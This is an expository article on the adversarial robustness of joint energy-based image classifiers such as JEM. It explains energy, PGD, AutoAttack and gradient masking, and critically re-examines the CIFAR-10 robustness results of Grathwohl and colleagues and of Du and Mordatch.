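# Adversarial robustness of joint energy-based classifiers

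## Classifiers read as energy-based models, and how robustness is measured

A joint energy-based classifier is an image classifier that is also a statistical model of images. It gives each image a score for every class, such as "cat" or "truck", and combines the same scores in a different way to rate how probable the image is. The best-known example is the Joint Energy-based Model (JEM), which Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues introduced in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). They trained it on labels and image likelihood together, and reported that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image fool it less easily than they fool an ordinary classifier. Evaluating that result requires some background in energy-based modelling and in how adversarial robustness is tested.

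### Logits and energy

An energy-based model gives each input x a single number, its energy E(x), and converts energy into probability by the rule

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The lower the energy, the more probable the input. Z is the normalising constant, the integral of exp(−E) over every possible image, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for realistic images, because even a 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers and the integral covers every combination of their values. Grathwohl and colleagues note that for most energy functions, one cannot even estimate Z reliably. An energy therefore determines a probability density only up to an unknown factor. Z cancels in ratios, however, so image a is exp(E(b) − E(a)) times as probable as image b.

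A classifier for K classes looks quite different at first. It maps an image to K real numbers, the logits, one per class. Write f(x)[y] for the logit of class y. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′]), with the sum running over all classes y′

JEM rests on a second reading of the same K numbers. Take the logit of class y as the negative energy of the pair "this image with this label":

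p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Adding this up over the labels leaves the probability of the image alone, Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z. Comparing that with the definition of energy gives

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y])

which is minus the LogSumExp of the logits. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) makes Z drop out and returns the ordinary softmax. So the second reading does not disturb the first: the network is the same, and so are its predictions.

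The energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Suppose there are three classes, and two images have logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3). The second set is the first with 3 subtracted from every entry. For the first image, the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which total 152.1, so the first class gets probability 148.4/152.1, or 0.976. For the second, they are 7.39, 0.14 and 0.05, which total 7.57, and the first class again gets 0.976. The network therefore classifies the two images identically, but their energies are −log 152.1 = −5.02 and −log 7.57 = −2.02. Because the first image's energy is lower by 3, it is e³, or about 20, times as probable under the model.

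(When one class dominates, LogSumExp is close to the largest logit, here 5.02 against 5. A rough reading of the energy is then "minus the top logit".)

Every classifier therefore has an energy function, even if it wasn't designed as an energy-based model. Ordinary training does not fix the level of this energy, because adding a constant to all the logits of an image changes the energy but not the standard cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(y|x) for the correct label y. JEM adds a term for the likelihood of the image, which uses this freedom to train the energy.

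Low energy is also weaker evidence that an image is normal than it might seem. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that an input can have high density and still be nearly impossible to sample from the model if the density around it is very low.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the altered image x′ lie within a small distance of the original x and that the classifier's label for x′ differ from the true one.

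Two norms are standard for measuring the size of a change to an image. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Epsilon (ε) is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker can alter every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than ε.

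Most comparisons between joint models and other classifiers use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes: plane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limits on changes to an image are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark from 2021 by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses both limits because changes of this size should not alter an image's true label. Some papers write 8/255 as 0.031.

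The two limits allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. A change of 0.5 to a single value, half its range, just fits within the L2 limit but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its norm and ε.

Neither norm describes what a real attacker would do, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the setting "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

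The network in most of the comparisons is Wide-ResNet-28-10, a convolutional image classifier with 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. Grathwohl and colleagues used it with one alteration. They removed batch normalisation, a component that rescales a layer's activations, so that the outputs would be deterministic functions of the input. On CIFAR-10 that alone raised the error of the plain classifier from 4.2% to 6.4%. Anyone who sets JEM's accuracy beside that of a standard Wide-ResNet should keep this in mind, since about two points of the difference have nothing to do with energy. (They later trained joint models with batch normalisation without trouble, and put the original choice down to caution in early experiments.)

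### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within ε. Checking every permitted change is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues cite proofs that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack, which searches for one harmful change per image, and count the images on which the attack fails.

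If such a search finds an adversarial example, the image is not robust. If it finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Adding more attacks and counting only the images that survive all of them can lower this bound but never raise it. Certification methods prove a lower bound, which is usually very loose unless certification was part of the training.

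A robust accuracy of 50% therefore means that the attacks tried so far have failed on 50% of images. Two models are comparable only if both have been tested with attacks of similar strength.

Robustness also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the full network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and look at the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming a white-box attacker, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. A defence may still use fresh random numbers that the attacker cannot predict, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

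### PGD and adversarial training

The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent, PGD. It starts from the image, or from a random point near it, and repeats two operations: take a step that increases the classifier's loss on the true label, then project back into the permitted region if the step has left it. For an L-infinity limit the update is

x_next = P(x + η · sign(∇L(x)))

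where L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, η is the step size and P is the projection. (The name has "descent" in it, though on the loss the attack climbs.)

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within ε:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

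The version by Madry and colleagues, which became the reference point for the field, uses PGD to approximately solve the inner maximisation at each training step, then trains the network on the attacked images. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence in a study of nine from a single 2018 conference, and it was one of only two whose robustness did not come from broken gradients.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute known weaknesses of plain PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The earlier logits illustrate the problem with the loss. Multiplying (5, 1, 0) by ten gives (50, 10, 0), which keeps the ranking of the classes the same. But the probability of the first class now differs from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so it rounds to exactly 1 in single-precision arithmetic. The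 gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in and the image is counted as robust.

This happened with a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues that had 81.3% clean accuracy. A cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, which made it look almost perfectly robust. The other attacks that Croce and Hein tried lowered it to between 41% and 48%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD was enough to reveal most of the overestimate.

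### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

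APGD-DLR is the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

with z_y the logit of the true class. For (5, 1, 0) this is −4/5, or −0.8. It is also −0.8 for (2, −2, −3) and for (50, 10, 0), because neither shifting nor rescaling the logits affects it. A defence cannot blunt this attack simply by inflating its logits. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss that tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.

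FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, while the two APGD attacks look for any such change within ε. Square is a black-box attack that tries random modifications, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. Robust accuracy was below the published value for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the model of Madry and colleagues, it fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. By the time of RobustBench, the best and second-best attacks on that model differed by 0.03 points, so its robust accuracy is about as settled as this method of measurement allows.

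AutoAttack remains the usual benchmark, though it was proposed as a minimal test. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to testing at a single ε, because robust accuracy falls as ε grows and the curves of two models can cross. In their L2 tests on CIFAR-10, moving ε away from the customary value shifted 17 of 20 defences by at least five places in the ranking. They also measured how close AutoAttack comes, over the whole curve, to the best result from a large pool of other attacks. In L-infinity it scored above 98 out of 100 on all 13 held-out models. For conventional robust classifiers, then, an AutoAttack figure at 8/255 overstates robustness only slightly, but it is less reliable for unconventional ones.

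### Randomness and gradient masking

Because a joint model assigns an energy to each input, its user can refine an input with a few small, noisy steps towards lower energy before classifying it. Because the steps are noisy, each run gives a slightly different answer and a slightly different gradient, so the gradient from a single run can mislead an attacker.

The standard way to attack a randomised defence is expectation over transformations (EOT), which runs the defence many times on the same input, averages the gradients, and steps along the average. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Croce and Hein used 20 runs per step for most of the randomised defences they tested. EOT multiplies the computation an attack needs by the number of runs, and it is not always enough. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers from its leaderboard for that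 reason, and it also excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop on the input before classifying it. Both exclusions apply to a joint model with refinement, but neither applies to the same model without it.

Noise is one cause of a wider problem, gradient masking. A defence masks its gradients if the local gradient "does not usefully align" with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024). Adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient cannot find them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes: operations with missing or wrong gradients, randomness, and long chains of computation through which gradients vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defences in their study owed their apparent robustness to one of these. Attacks tailored to the cause broke six of the seven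 completely and the other partially.

Masking tends to show itself when attacks perform in an order that makes no sense. Athalye and colleagues list five signs, and Carlini and colleagues add the transfer attack to the second of them:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. The iterated search has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. The same goes for a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute network and simply tries them on the defended one.
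- The attack still fails on some images when ε is unlimited. An attacker who may replace the whole image should always win.
- Random sampling within ε turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

A model by Xiao and colleagues shows the second sign. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack lowered that to 32.3%, and Square, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.4%. AutoAttack's four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then reran Square with 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. They have since added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square lowers the result of the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points.

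The presence of these signs is good evidence of masking, but their absence does not prove that a defence is robust, though researchers came to treat it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defence that passes the five-sign test but still gets its robustness mainly from masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues had already said that the items on their own, longer checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient.

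Attackers design an adaptive attack by hand against one particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents the procedure on thirteen published defences. The attackers read each paper and its code to find reasons the defence might fail, wrote a loss function that gradient descent might be able to optimise, and revised it after each attempt. This work is slow, so a defence that few people care about may never be tested this way.

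## How joint training works and why it might resist attacks

JEM adds a likelihood term to the usual cross-entropy loss. This term takes the most computation in training because each step has to generate artificial images to compare with the real ones.

### The likelihood gradient

Making a training image x more probable means raising log p(x), which equals −E(x) − log Z. Training does not need Z itself, only the gradient of log Z with respect to the network's weights θ. Differentiating log Z brings a factor of −∇E inside the integral and divides the result by Z, which gives an average over the model's own distribution. So

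∇ log p(x) = [average of ∇E(x′) over images x′ drawn from the model] − ∇E(x)

with all gradients taken with respect to θ. A step along this gradient lowers the energy of the real image and raises the energy of images that the model currently rates as probable. Once the model's samples are distributed like the data, the two terms cancel on average. The formula therefore replaces an impossible integral with a merely difficult task, drawing samples from the model.

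One could apply the formula directly to the joint probability p(x, y). Grathwohl and colleagues instead split the objective:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

Joint training splits the objective into log p(x) and log p(y|x) because a sampler stopped after finitely many steps gives a biased gradient. The split confines this bias to log p(x). The classifier term log p(y|x) does not contain the normalizing constant Z and needs no sampling, so ordinary cross-entropy trains it without bias.

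Earlier energy-based classifiers instead split log p(x, y) into log p(x|y) + log p(y), which treats each class as a separate energy-based model with its own unknown constant. Deciding between "cat" and "truck" then requires the ratio of their two constants. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and got 49.6% clean accuracy. Grathwohl and colleagues got 30.1% accuracy when they trained JEM with the p(x|y) split, compared with 92.9% with their own.

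### One training step

Each step of JEM training on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images, scale the pixel values to run from −1 to 1, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. Compute the cross-entropy.
2. Choose a starting image for each Langevin chain. With probability 95% it is an earlier sample from the replay buffer, which holds 10,000 of them. Otherwise it is uniform random noise.
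3. Run 20 Langevin steps. Each one moves the image down the energy gradient, this time with respect to the pixels, and adds a little noise: x_next = x − ∇E(x) + noise with standard deviation 0.01.
4. Add up the loss −log p(y|x) + E(x) − E(x̂), where x is the real image and x̂ the finished sample, and update the weights to reduce it.
5. Put the finished samples into the buffer.

(The paper's pseudocode prints the energy part of the loss with the opposite sign. Minimising that version would raise the energy of real images.)

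The replay buffer comes from Du and Mordatch, who adapted it from an older method, persistent contrastive divergence. It saves computation by letting a chain continue over many training steps. If each finished sample replaces the one it started from, and 5% of chains restart at each use, a chain lasts an average of 20 rounds of 20 Langevin steps, or 400 steps in total. When Grathwohl and colleagues started every chain afresh, they needed at least 80 steps per update for stable training, and even those runs eventually diverged.

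With the buffer, images from young chains almost always looked like frogs and those from old chains like cars, so a chain's age encoded what its image showed. The researchers attributed this to a flaw in the method. Training was also less stable with the buffer than with fresh chains, and runs regularly diverged.

The chains follow the energy of the image alone, with no class specified. Grathwohl and colleagues also tried picking a class at random and increasing its logit, which produced better-looking images but slightly lower accuracy, 91.2%. In either case, a Langevin step takes about as much computation as one training iteration of an ordinary classifier, so an update with 20 steps takes roughly 20 times as much. Training ran for 150 passes through the data and took about 36 hours on a single GPU.

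### The sampler is not a valid one

A proper Langevin sampler uses a single number α to set both the step and the noise. It multiplies the gradient by α/2, adds noise with variance α, and shrinks α over time. Under those conditions, the samples converge to the model's distribution as the number of steps grows.

JEM multiplies the gradient by 1, which corresponds to α = 2. The matching noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.41, which would overwhelm the image because pixel values only run from −1 to 1. Grathwohl and colleagues describe this as a general problem with the proper setting, since any step large enough to be informative comes with enough noise to overwhelm the gradient. They therefore set the noise separately, at 0.01, and kept the step size constant. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler, but say that most recent work on large energy-based models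 had taken the same shortcut with good results.

The variance of the noise is 20,000 times too small for the step. Ignoring the errors from taking large steps, this is like sampling from a model whose energies have all been multiplied by 20,000, so the chain moves almost straight to the nearest low point in energy. In *JEM++*, a later version of the method, Yang and Ji (2021) confirmed an earlier finding that the noise hardly matters, and they treat the sampler as approximate gradient descent on the energy.

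JEM raises the energy of whatever images it reaches in 20 downhill steps from the buffer or from noise, so these images are not a fair sample of what the model rates as probable. The energy is still useful for comparing images, but exp(−E) is only loosely a maximum-likelihood estimate of their probability.

### Resemblance to adversarial training

Before JEM, Du and Mordatch had already reported that an energy-based classifier was robust on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, but their result can't isolate the effect of energy-based training. They also applied spectral normalisation to every layer, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change with its input and should by itself make small perturbations less harmful. In addition, their attack had no access to the gradients of the sampling steps they ran before classifying.

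Grathwohl and colleagues begin their own case with a similarity between training procedures. Adversarial training and JEM both use gradients to construct an input that strongly activates some output of the network, then change the weights to reduce that activation. Yang and Ji put this into symbols. If one drops the noise, the likelihood part of JEM training approximately solves

max over θ of [ min over x′ of E(x′) − E(x) ]

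where x is a real image. Like adversarial training, this is a contest between an inner search over images and an outer search over weights.

The two inner searches have different targets, however. PGD searches within ε of a training image for a point that the classifier mislabels. JEM's chain starts from noise or an old sample and moves towards low energy, with no limit on how far it can go and no regard to labels. Adversarial training therefore penalises the errors that an attacker will later look for, whereas JEM penalises images to which the model assigns too much probability, wherever they lie. If JEM is robust to small changes around real photographs, that robustness must be a by-product of its training.

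### Smooth energy and the rival logits

Joint training might produce robustness as a by-product by making the energy function smooth. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) states that energy-based training can produce a smooth energy function around real data. If the energy hardly changes near a photograph, one might expect the label to be stable there too.

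That inference fails because energy and label depend on the logits in different ways. The gradient of LogSumExp (minus the energy) with respect to the image is

∇ LogSumExp = Σ p(y|x) ∇f(x)[y]

Up to sign, the energy's gradient is the sum of the logits' gradients, each weighted by the probability of its class. At a confidently classified image, nearly all the weight falls on the winning logit. If the energy is flat there, the winning logit is flat too, but the logit of a class with probability 0.0001 can have a very large gradient and barely affect the sum. The label depends on which logit is largest, so an attacker can use that steep logit to change it.

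In a made-up one-dimensional example with two classes, let d be the change to the image. The logit of the true class is constant, f1 = 5, while the logit of the other class is f2 = −5 + 100d.

| d | f2 | Probability of true class | Energy | Density relative to d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.99995 | −5.00 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.993 | −5.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 | −5.69 | 2.0 |
| 0.11 | 6 | 0.27 | −6.31 | 3.7 |
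| 0.15 | 10 | 0.007 | −10.01 | 149 |

At d = 0, the rival logit rises at a rate of 100, but LogSumExp rises at only 0.0045, so the energy is nearly flat, and it stays that way halfway to the boundary. At d = 0.11, the label has flipped, yet the model assigns this point about 3.7 times the probability density of the original image. Climbing the density from there moves the point further from its true class, because density increases with d.

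Smooth energy protects against attacks that lower the true logit but does little against those that raise a rival. Suppose the rival stays at −5 and the attacker lowers the true logit from 5 to −6. The label flips, but the energy also rises from −5.00 to 4.69. If a model's energy changes slowly around its training images, a small perturbation would not produce such a large rise.

The example shows what a smooth energy permits, but it is not a finding about trained models. JEM's training can correct such a flaw, but only if the sampler reaches the affected points. If the model assigns the point at d = 0.11 a higher probability than a real image, and real images never appear there, an accurate sampler would produce points like it too often, and training would raise their energy.

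In one dimension, a sampling chain that started at a training image (d = 0), with JEM's step size and no noise, would cross into the wrong class on its fifth step. But JEM's chains don't start at training images, and nothing steers them to within 8/255 of any particular one in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

Joint training may still improve robustness indirectly. A network applies the same filters to every image, so a pattern that easily raises the "truck" logit in a generated sample probably raises it in photographs too. Langevin chains tend to find such patterns because these patterns lower the energy quickly, and training then weakens their effect. This seems the most plausible mechanism for robustness in JEM, but experiments have to measure how much carries over from samples to photographs.

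### Whether adversarial images have low density

The remaining argument starts from Grathwohl and colleagues' observation that an altered image can be close to a real one and still have low density under the model. They argue that it is unsurprising when a classifier mislabels such an image, since few or no inputs like it appeared in training. The same premise motivates refinement, because if attacked images have low density, a few steps towards higher density might undo the attack.

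Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, saying that adversarial changes "almost surely" push images from high-density regions into low-density ones. They measured the energy gap between clean CIFAR-10 images and their attacked versions. The mean gap was 10.18 for a standard classifier, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 for a network adversarially trained with PGD. On this measure, JEM lies between the other two, as the argument predicts.

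The problem is that their graphs show the joint energy of an image with its label, E(x, y), which is minus the logit of that label. An attack is designed to lower the true label's logit relative to the others, so it will almost inevitably raise this energy. The density of the image depends on E(x), which can fall while E(x, y) rises. In the table above, the joint energy of the true class stays at −5 while E(x) falls.

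Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, make the relation between the two exact:

cross-entropy loss = E(x, y) − E(x)

An attacker who increases this loss raises E(x, y) and lowers E(x). An untargeted PGD attack, which accepts any wrong label, therefore tends to move towards images that the model rates as more probable.

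Experiments on ordinary classifiers show that this pull is strong. In *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, Beadini and Masi (2023) found that images attacked with PGD at ε = 8/255 had much lower energy than clean ones, and that more attack steps lowered it further. On CIFAR-10, flagging every image with energy below a threshold caught 98.4% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones.

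They then evaded their own detector by adding a term to the attack that rewards high energy, which gave the attacked images about the same energy as clean ones. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, accuracy still fell to zero within a few dozen steps. So adversarial examples exist at ordinary densities as well as unusually high ones.

Mirza and colleagues compared a wider range of attacks on a standard Wide-ResNet-28-10 and found that the density the model assigns to attacked images depends on the loss the attacker uses. Targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong label, raised E(x), whereas PGD lowered it. For Square and for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the margin between logits, the energies of attacked and clean images overlapped completely.

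The premise that attacked images have low density conflates two meanings of "density". These images are rare in the real world, so the classifier was trained on few like them. But a model can still assign them high density, and the model's density is the only one its user can compute or increase by adjusting an image.

None of these experiments with E(x) used JEM, so they provide only limited evidence about it. The identity for the cross-entropy loss also holds for JEM, so the pull towards higher density exists there too, but the likelihood term in JEM's training may have weakened it. Joint-energy gaps like those of Jiang and colleagues aren't enough to determine whether it did.

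JEM's density is unlikely to single out a photograph whose pixels have changed by 8/255, because it often gives a photograph of a house number a higher density than a CIFAR-10 image. Grathwohl and colleagues tested how well the density separates CIFAR-10 images from other kinds. They measured the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher density than a random image from the other set, so guessing would score 0.5. JEM scored 1.0 against pure noise, but only 0.67 against house numbers, 0.75 against celebrity faces and 0.51 against blank images.

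The density also varies with features that have little to do with how normal an image is. When Grathwohl and colleagues ranked JEM's generated samples by density, the top 100 were all cars, and within each class the highest-ranked samples had white backgrounds. An attack that makes JEM classify a frog as a car may therefore raise the image's density by changing the class.

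## The first robustness results for the classifier without refinement

JEM-0 is the JEM classifier with no Langevin steps on the input. At test time it works like any other network, so ordinary attacks apply to it, and any robustness it has must come from its training. Attacks on JEM-0 therefore directly test whether likelihood training on generated samples also makes the classifier robust to perturbed photographs.

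### How Grathwohl and colleagues attacked it

Grathwohl and colleagues ran white-box PGD from Foolbox, a library of attacks, once under an L-infinity limit and once under an L2 limit. Each attack took 40 steps and had 20 random restarts. For each image, they used a binary search to look for the smallest limit ε at which PGD could fool the network. They don't report the step size, although a badly chosen one can make the attack fail.

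The attacks used only 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the same 300 for every model, because they required so much compute. Much of that compute went to the versions with refinement. JEM-0 alone requires little enough that Croce and Hein later attacked it on all 10,000 test images.

The comparison included a standard classifier, a network adversarially trained for the norm used in each attack, and a randomised smoothing model by Salman and colleagues. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, which lets researchers prove a lower bound on robustness.

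### Reading the curves

The binary search gives one distance for each of the 300 images, and a curve of accuracy against ε summarises these distances. The curve's height at a given ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted class PGD can change only with a perturbation larger than ε.

Suppose there are five images. The network misclassifies the first even when it is unperturbed, and PGD needs changes of 2/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 11/255 to fool it on the others. Accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. A curve built this way cannot rise as ε grows. Like any measured robust accuracy, each point on the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those 300 images.

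Grathwohl and colleagues published their PGD results only as plots. When Croce and Hein re-tested the model, they listed its published accuracy under L-infinity attack as 50.8% at 4/255 and 19.8% at 8/255. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of images out of 300, so both are almost certainly readings from the plot and could be off by a percentage point or so.

On those readings, a change of about 4/255 per pixel value is enough to make JEM-0 misclassify half of the images. For another 31%, the smallest successful change that PGD found is between 4/255 and 8/255.

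### What the comparison showed

Grathwohl and colleagues claimed that JEM-0 is "noticeably more robust" than the standard classifier, and concluded that adding energy-based training can by itself make a classifier more robust. They say they trained all their models with the same settings, so the likelihood term is the most plausible cause of the difference. Some benefit of training on generated samples seems to carry over to photographs.

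The JEM paper reports that JEM is less accurate than both adversarial training and randomised smoothing for many values of ε. At ε = 8/255, the published accuracy of the network of Madry and colleagues is 47.0%, more than twice JEM-0's 19.8%. At ε = 0, JEM-0 is more accurate, with about 93% against the Madry network's 87%, so the two accuracy curves must cross somewhere below 8/255.

JEM's advantage is that it gains robustness while losing only about 0.7 points of clean accuracy compared with the same network trained as a plain classifier, also without batch normalisation.

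A second argument in JEM's favour is that its training involves no norm, and Grathwohl and colleagues attacked the same JEM model under both norms. Each adversarially trained network had been trained for the norm used to attack it, and such networks lose a lot of robustness when an attacker switches to another norm. This is a fair point about generality, but it doesn't make JEM-0 more robust than those networks under either norm. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, tested the pretrained JEM-0 with AutoAttack under L2 at ε = 0.5. It scored 40.5%, against 0.0% for a plain network and about 70% for two networks adversarially trained at that ε.

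Other researchers have found the same ranking with PGD. Yang and Ji ran Foolbox's version under both norms and found JEM more robust than a standard classifier but less robust than an adversarially trained one. They point out that the adversarially trained network had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of attack used in the test, while JEM was not trained on PGD images. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) also reports that JEM is more robust than a standard classifier under PGD in both norms. These repeated results make the ranking more credible, but they are weaker evidence of the absolute level of JEM's robustness, because a weakness in PGD would affect all of them.

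### What 300 images can show

An accuracy p measured on n random images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 300, that is 2.9 points, so the 95% margin is about ±5.7 points. The 50.8% accuracy at 4/255 is therefore compatible with about 45% to 56% on the full test set. For the 19.8% accuracy, the margin is ±4.5 points, giving a range of about 15% to 24%.

The whole curve comes from the same 300 images, so errors at different values of ε are not independent. If the sample contained unusually easy images, the entire curve would be too high, and a reader could not detect this from its smooth shape.

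Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because all the models were tested on the same 300 images. Only the images on which two models disagree contribute to the error in the difference between them. If one model withstands the attack on 45 images where the other fails, and the reverse happens on 15, the difference is 10 points with a margin of 4.9. With two separate samples of 300 and accuracies near 50%, the margin would be 8 points.

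The sample is therefore large enough to separate JEM-0 from the Madry network at 8/255, but too small to distinguish curves within a few points of each other. The small sample also can't explain why AutoAttack later gave only 42.6% at 4/255 and 6.4% at 8/255, since both values are outside the ranges above.

### Attacks without gradients

Grathwohl and colleagues also ran two attacks that use no gradients, to check that PGD had not failed merely because gradients vanished. The boundary attack starts from an image that the network assigns to another class. It moves this image towards the original in small random steps and keeps only the steps that leave the label wrong. The usual random starting image often failed against JEM, so they started from a correctly classified image of a different class, which they chose using the network's top two predictions for the image under attack. The pointwise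 attack also starts from a misclassified image, but moves its pixel values one at a time towards those of the original.

JEM-0 was more robust than the standard classifier under both attacks, as it had been under PGD. PGD was more successful than either, which Grathwohl and colleagues took as clear evidence that the gradients it relied on were usable.

They worried mainly about gradients that pass through the sampling steps, but JEM-0 has no sampling steps. For JEM-0, the result rules out one familiar sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. However, the boundary and pointwise attacks are fairly weak, and the pointwise attack tries to change few pixels rather than keep the L2 or L-infinity distance small. Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, is stronger and so provides better evidence. When Croce and Hein ran it on JEM-0, it also did far worse than the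 gradient attacks.

So JEM-0's gradients do lead to adversarial examples. But this PGD attack may not have found the nearest ones, because an attack can outperform a weak attack and still fall short of the best possible one.

### The earlier claim for IGEBM

Du and Mordatch had earlier claimed robustness for their classifier, which computes a separate energy for each class and picks the class with the lowest. Grathwohl and colleagues call this classifier IGEBM, after the title of Du and Mordatch's paper.

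Du and Mordatch attacked IGEBM with 20 steps of PGD, using its negative energies as logits. Before classifying each attacked image, they ran ten sampling steps from it for each class, so they did not test the classifier without refinement. They reported that IGEBM was "very robust" and that it outperformed the Madry network under L-infinity attacks with ε above 13/255.

The main problem with this comparison is IGEBM's low clean accuracy of 49.6%, which Grathwohl and colleagues list as 49.1%. The Madry network classifies nearly as many images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255 as IGEBM does without an attack. IGEBM is more accurate only at values of ε well above 8/255, the value for which the Madry network was trained.

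Higher accuracy at large ε can also mean very little. A program that labels every image "cat" scores 10% on CIFAR-10 at any ε, so it eventually outperforms every classifier whose accuracy falls below 10%. IGEBM is much better than that program, but the same caution applies because its accuracy starts low and falls slowly. The slow fall is impressive only if the attack was strong.

There is a reason to doubt that it was. Du and Mordatch also tried a PGD attack that took the sampling steps into account, and found it less successful than the attack that ignored them. An attacker who knows more about a defence should not do worse, so PGD probably had trouble optimising through the sampling steps.

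Peer review did little to test the claim. One NeurIPS reviewer of Du and Mordatch's paper credited it with state-of-the-art adversarial robustness. Another, who said they did not know the literature on adversarial examples well, found the robustness section "somewhat difficult to follow".

Grathwohl and colleagues accepted the finding that energy-based models can be robust, but thought IGEBM was too inaccurate a classifier for its robustness to be of much practical use. Their contribution was to report robustness in an accurate classifier.

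### Confident "car" images from noise

Grathwohl and colleagues ran one more test without refinement, this time with no limit on the size of the change. They started from random noise and adjusted the image to increase the probability of the class "car" until it exceeded 0.9. The standard classifier's images still looked like unstructured noise. Images from a network adversarially trained at L2 0.5 had some structure but were not realistic, while JEM's had recognisable features of cars. Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that JEM "does not confidently classify nonsensical images".

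The images show that when this search starts from noise, JEM assigns high confidence to "car" only once the image looks something like a car, but the conclusion about nonsensical images in general is too strong. The test covers only the class "car", which is a favourable choice because JEM's sampling already tends strongly towards cars. The search also starts from noise, as some of JEM's sampling chains do during training, so training has already corrected the network in that region.

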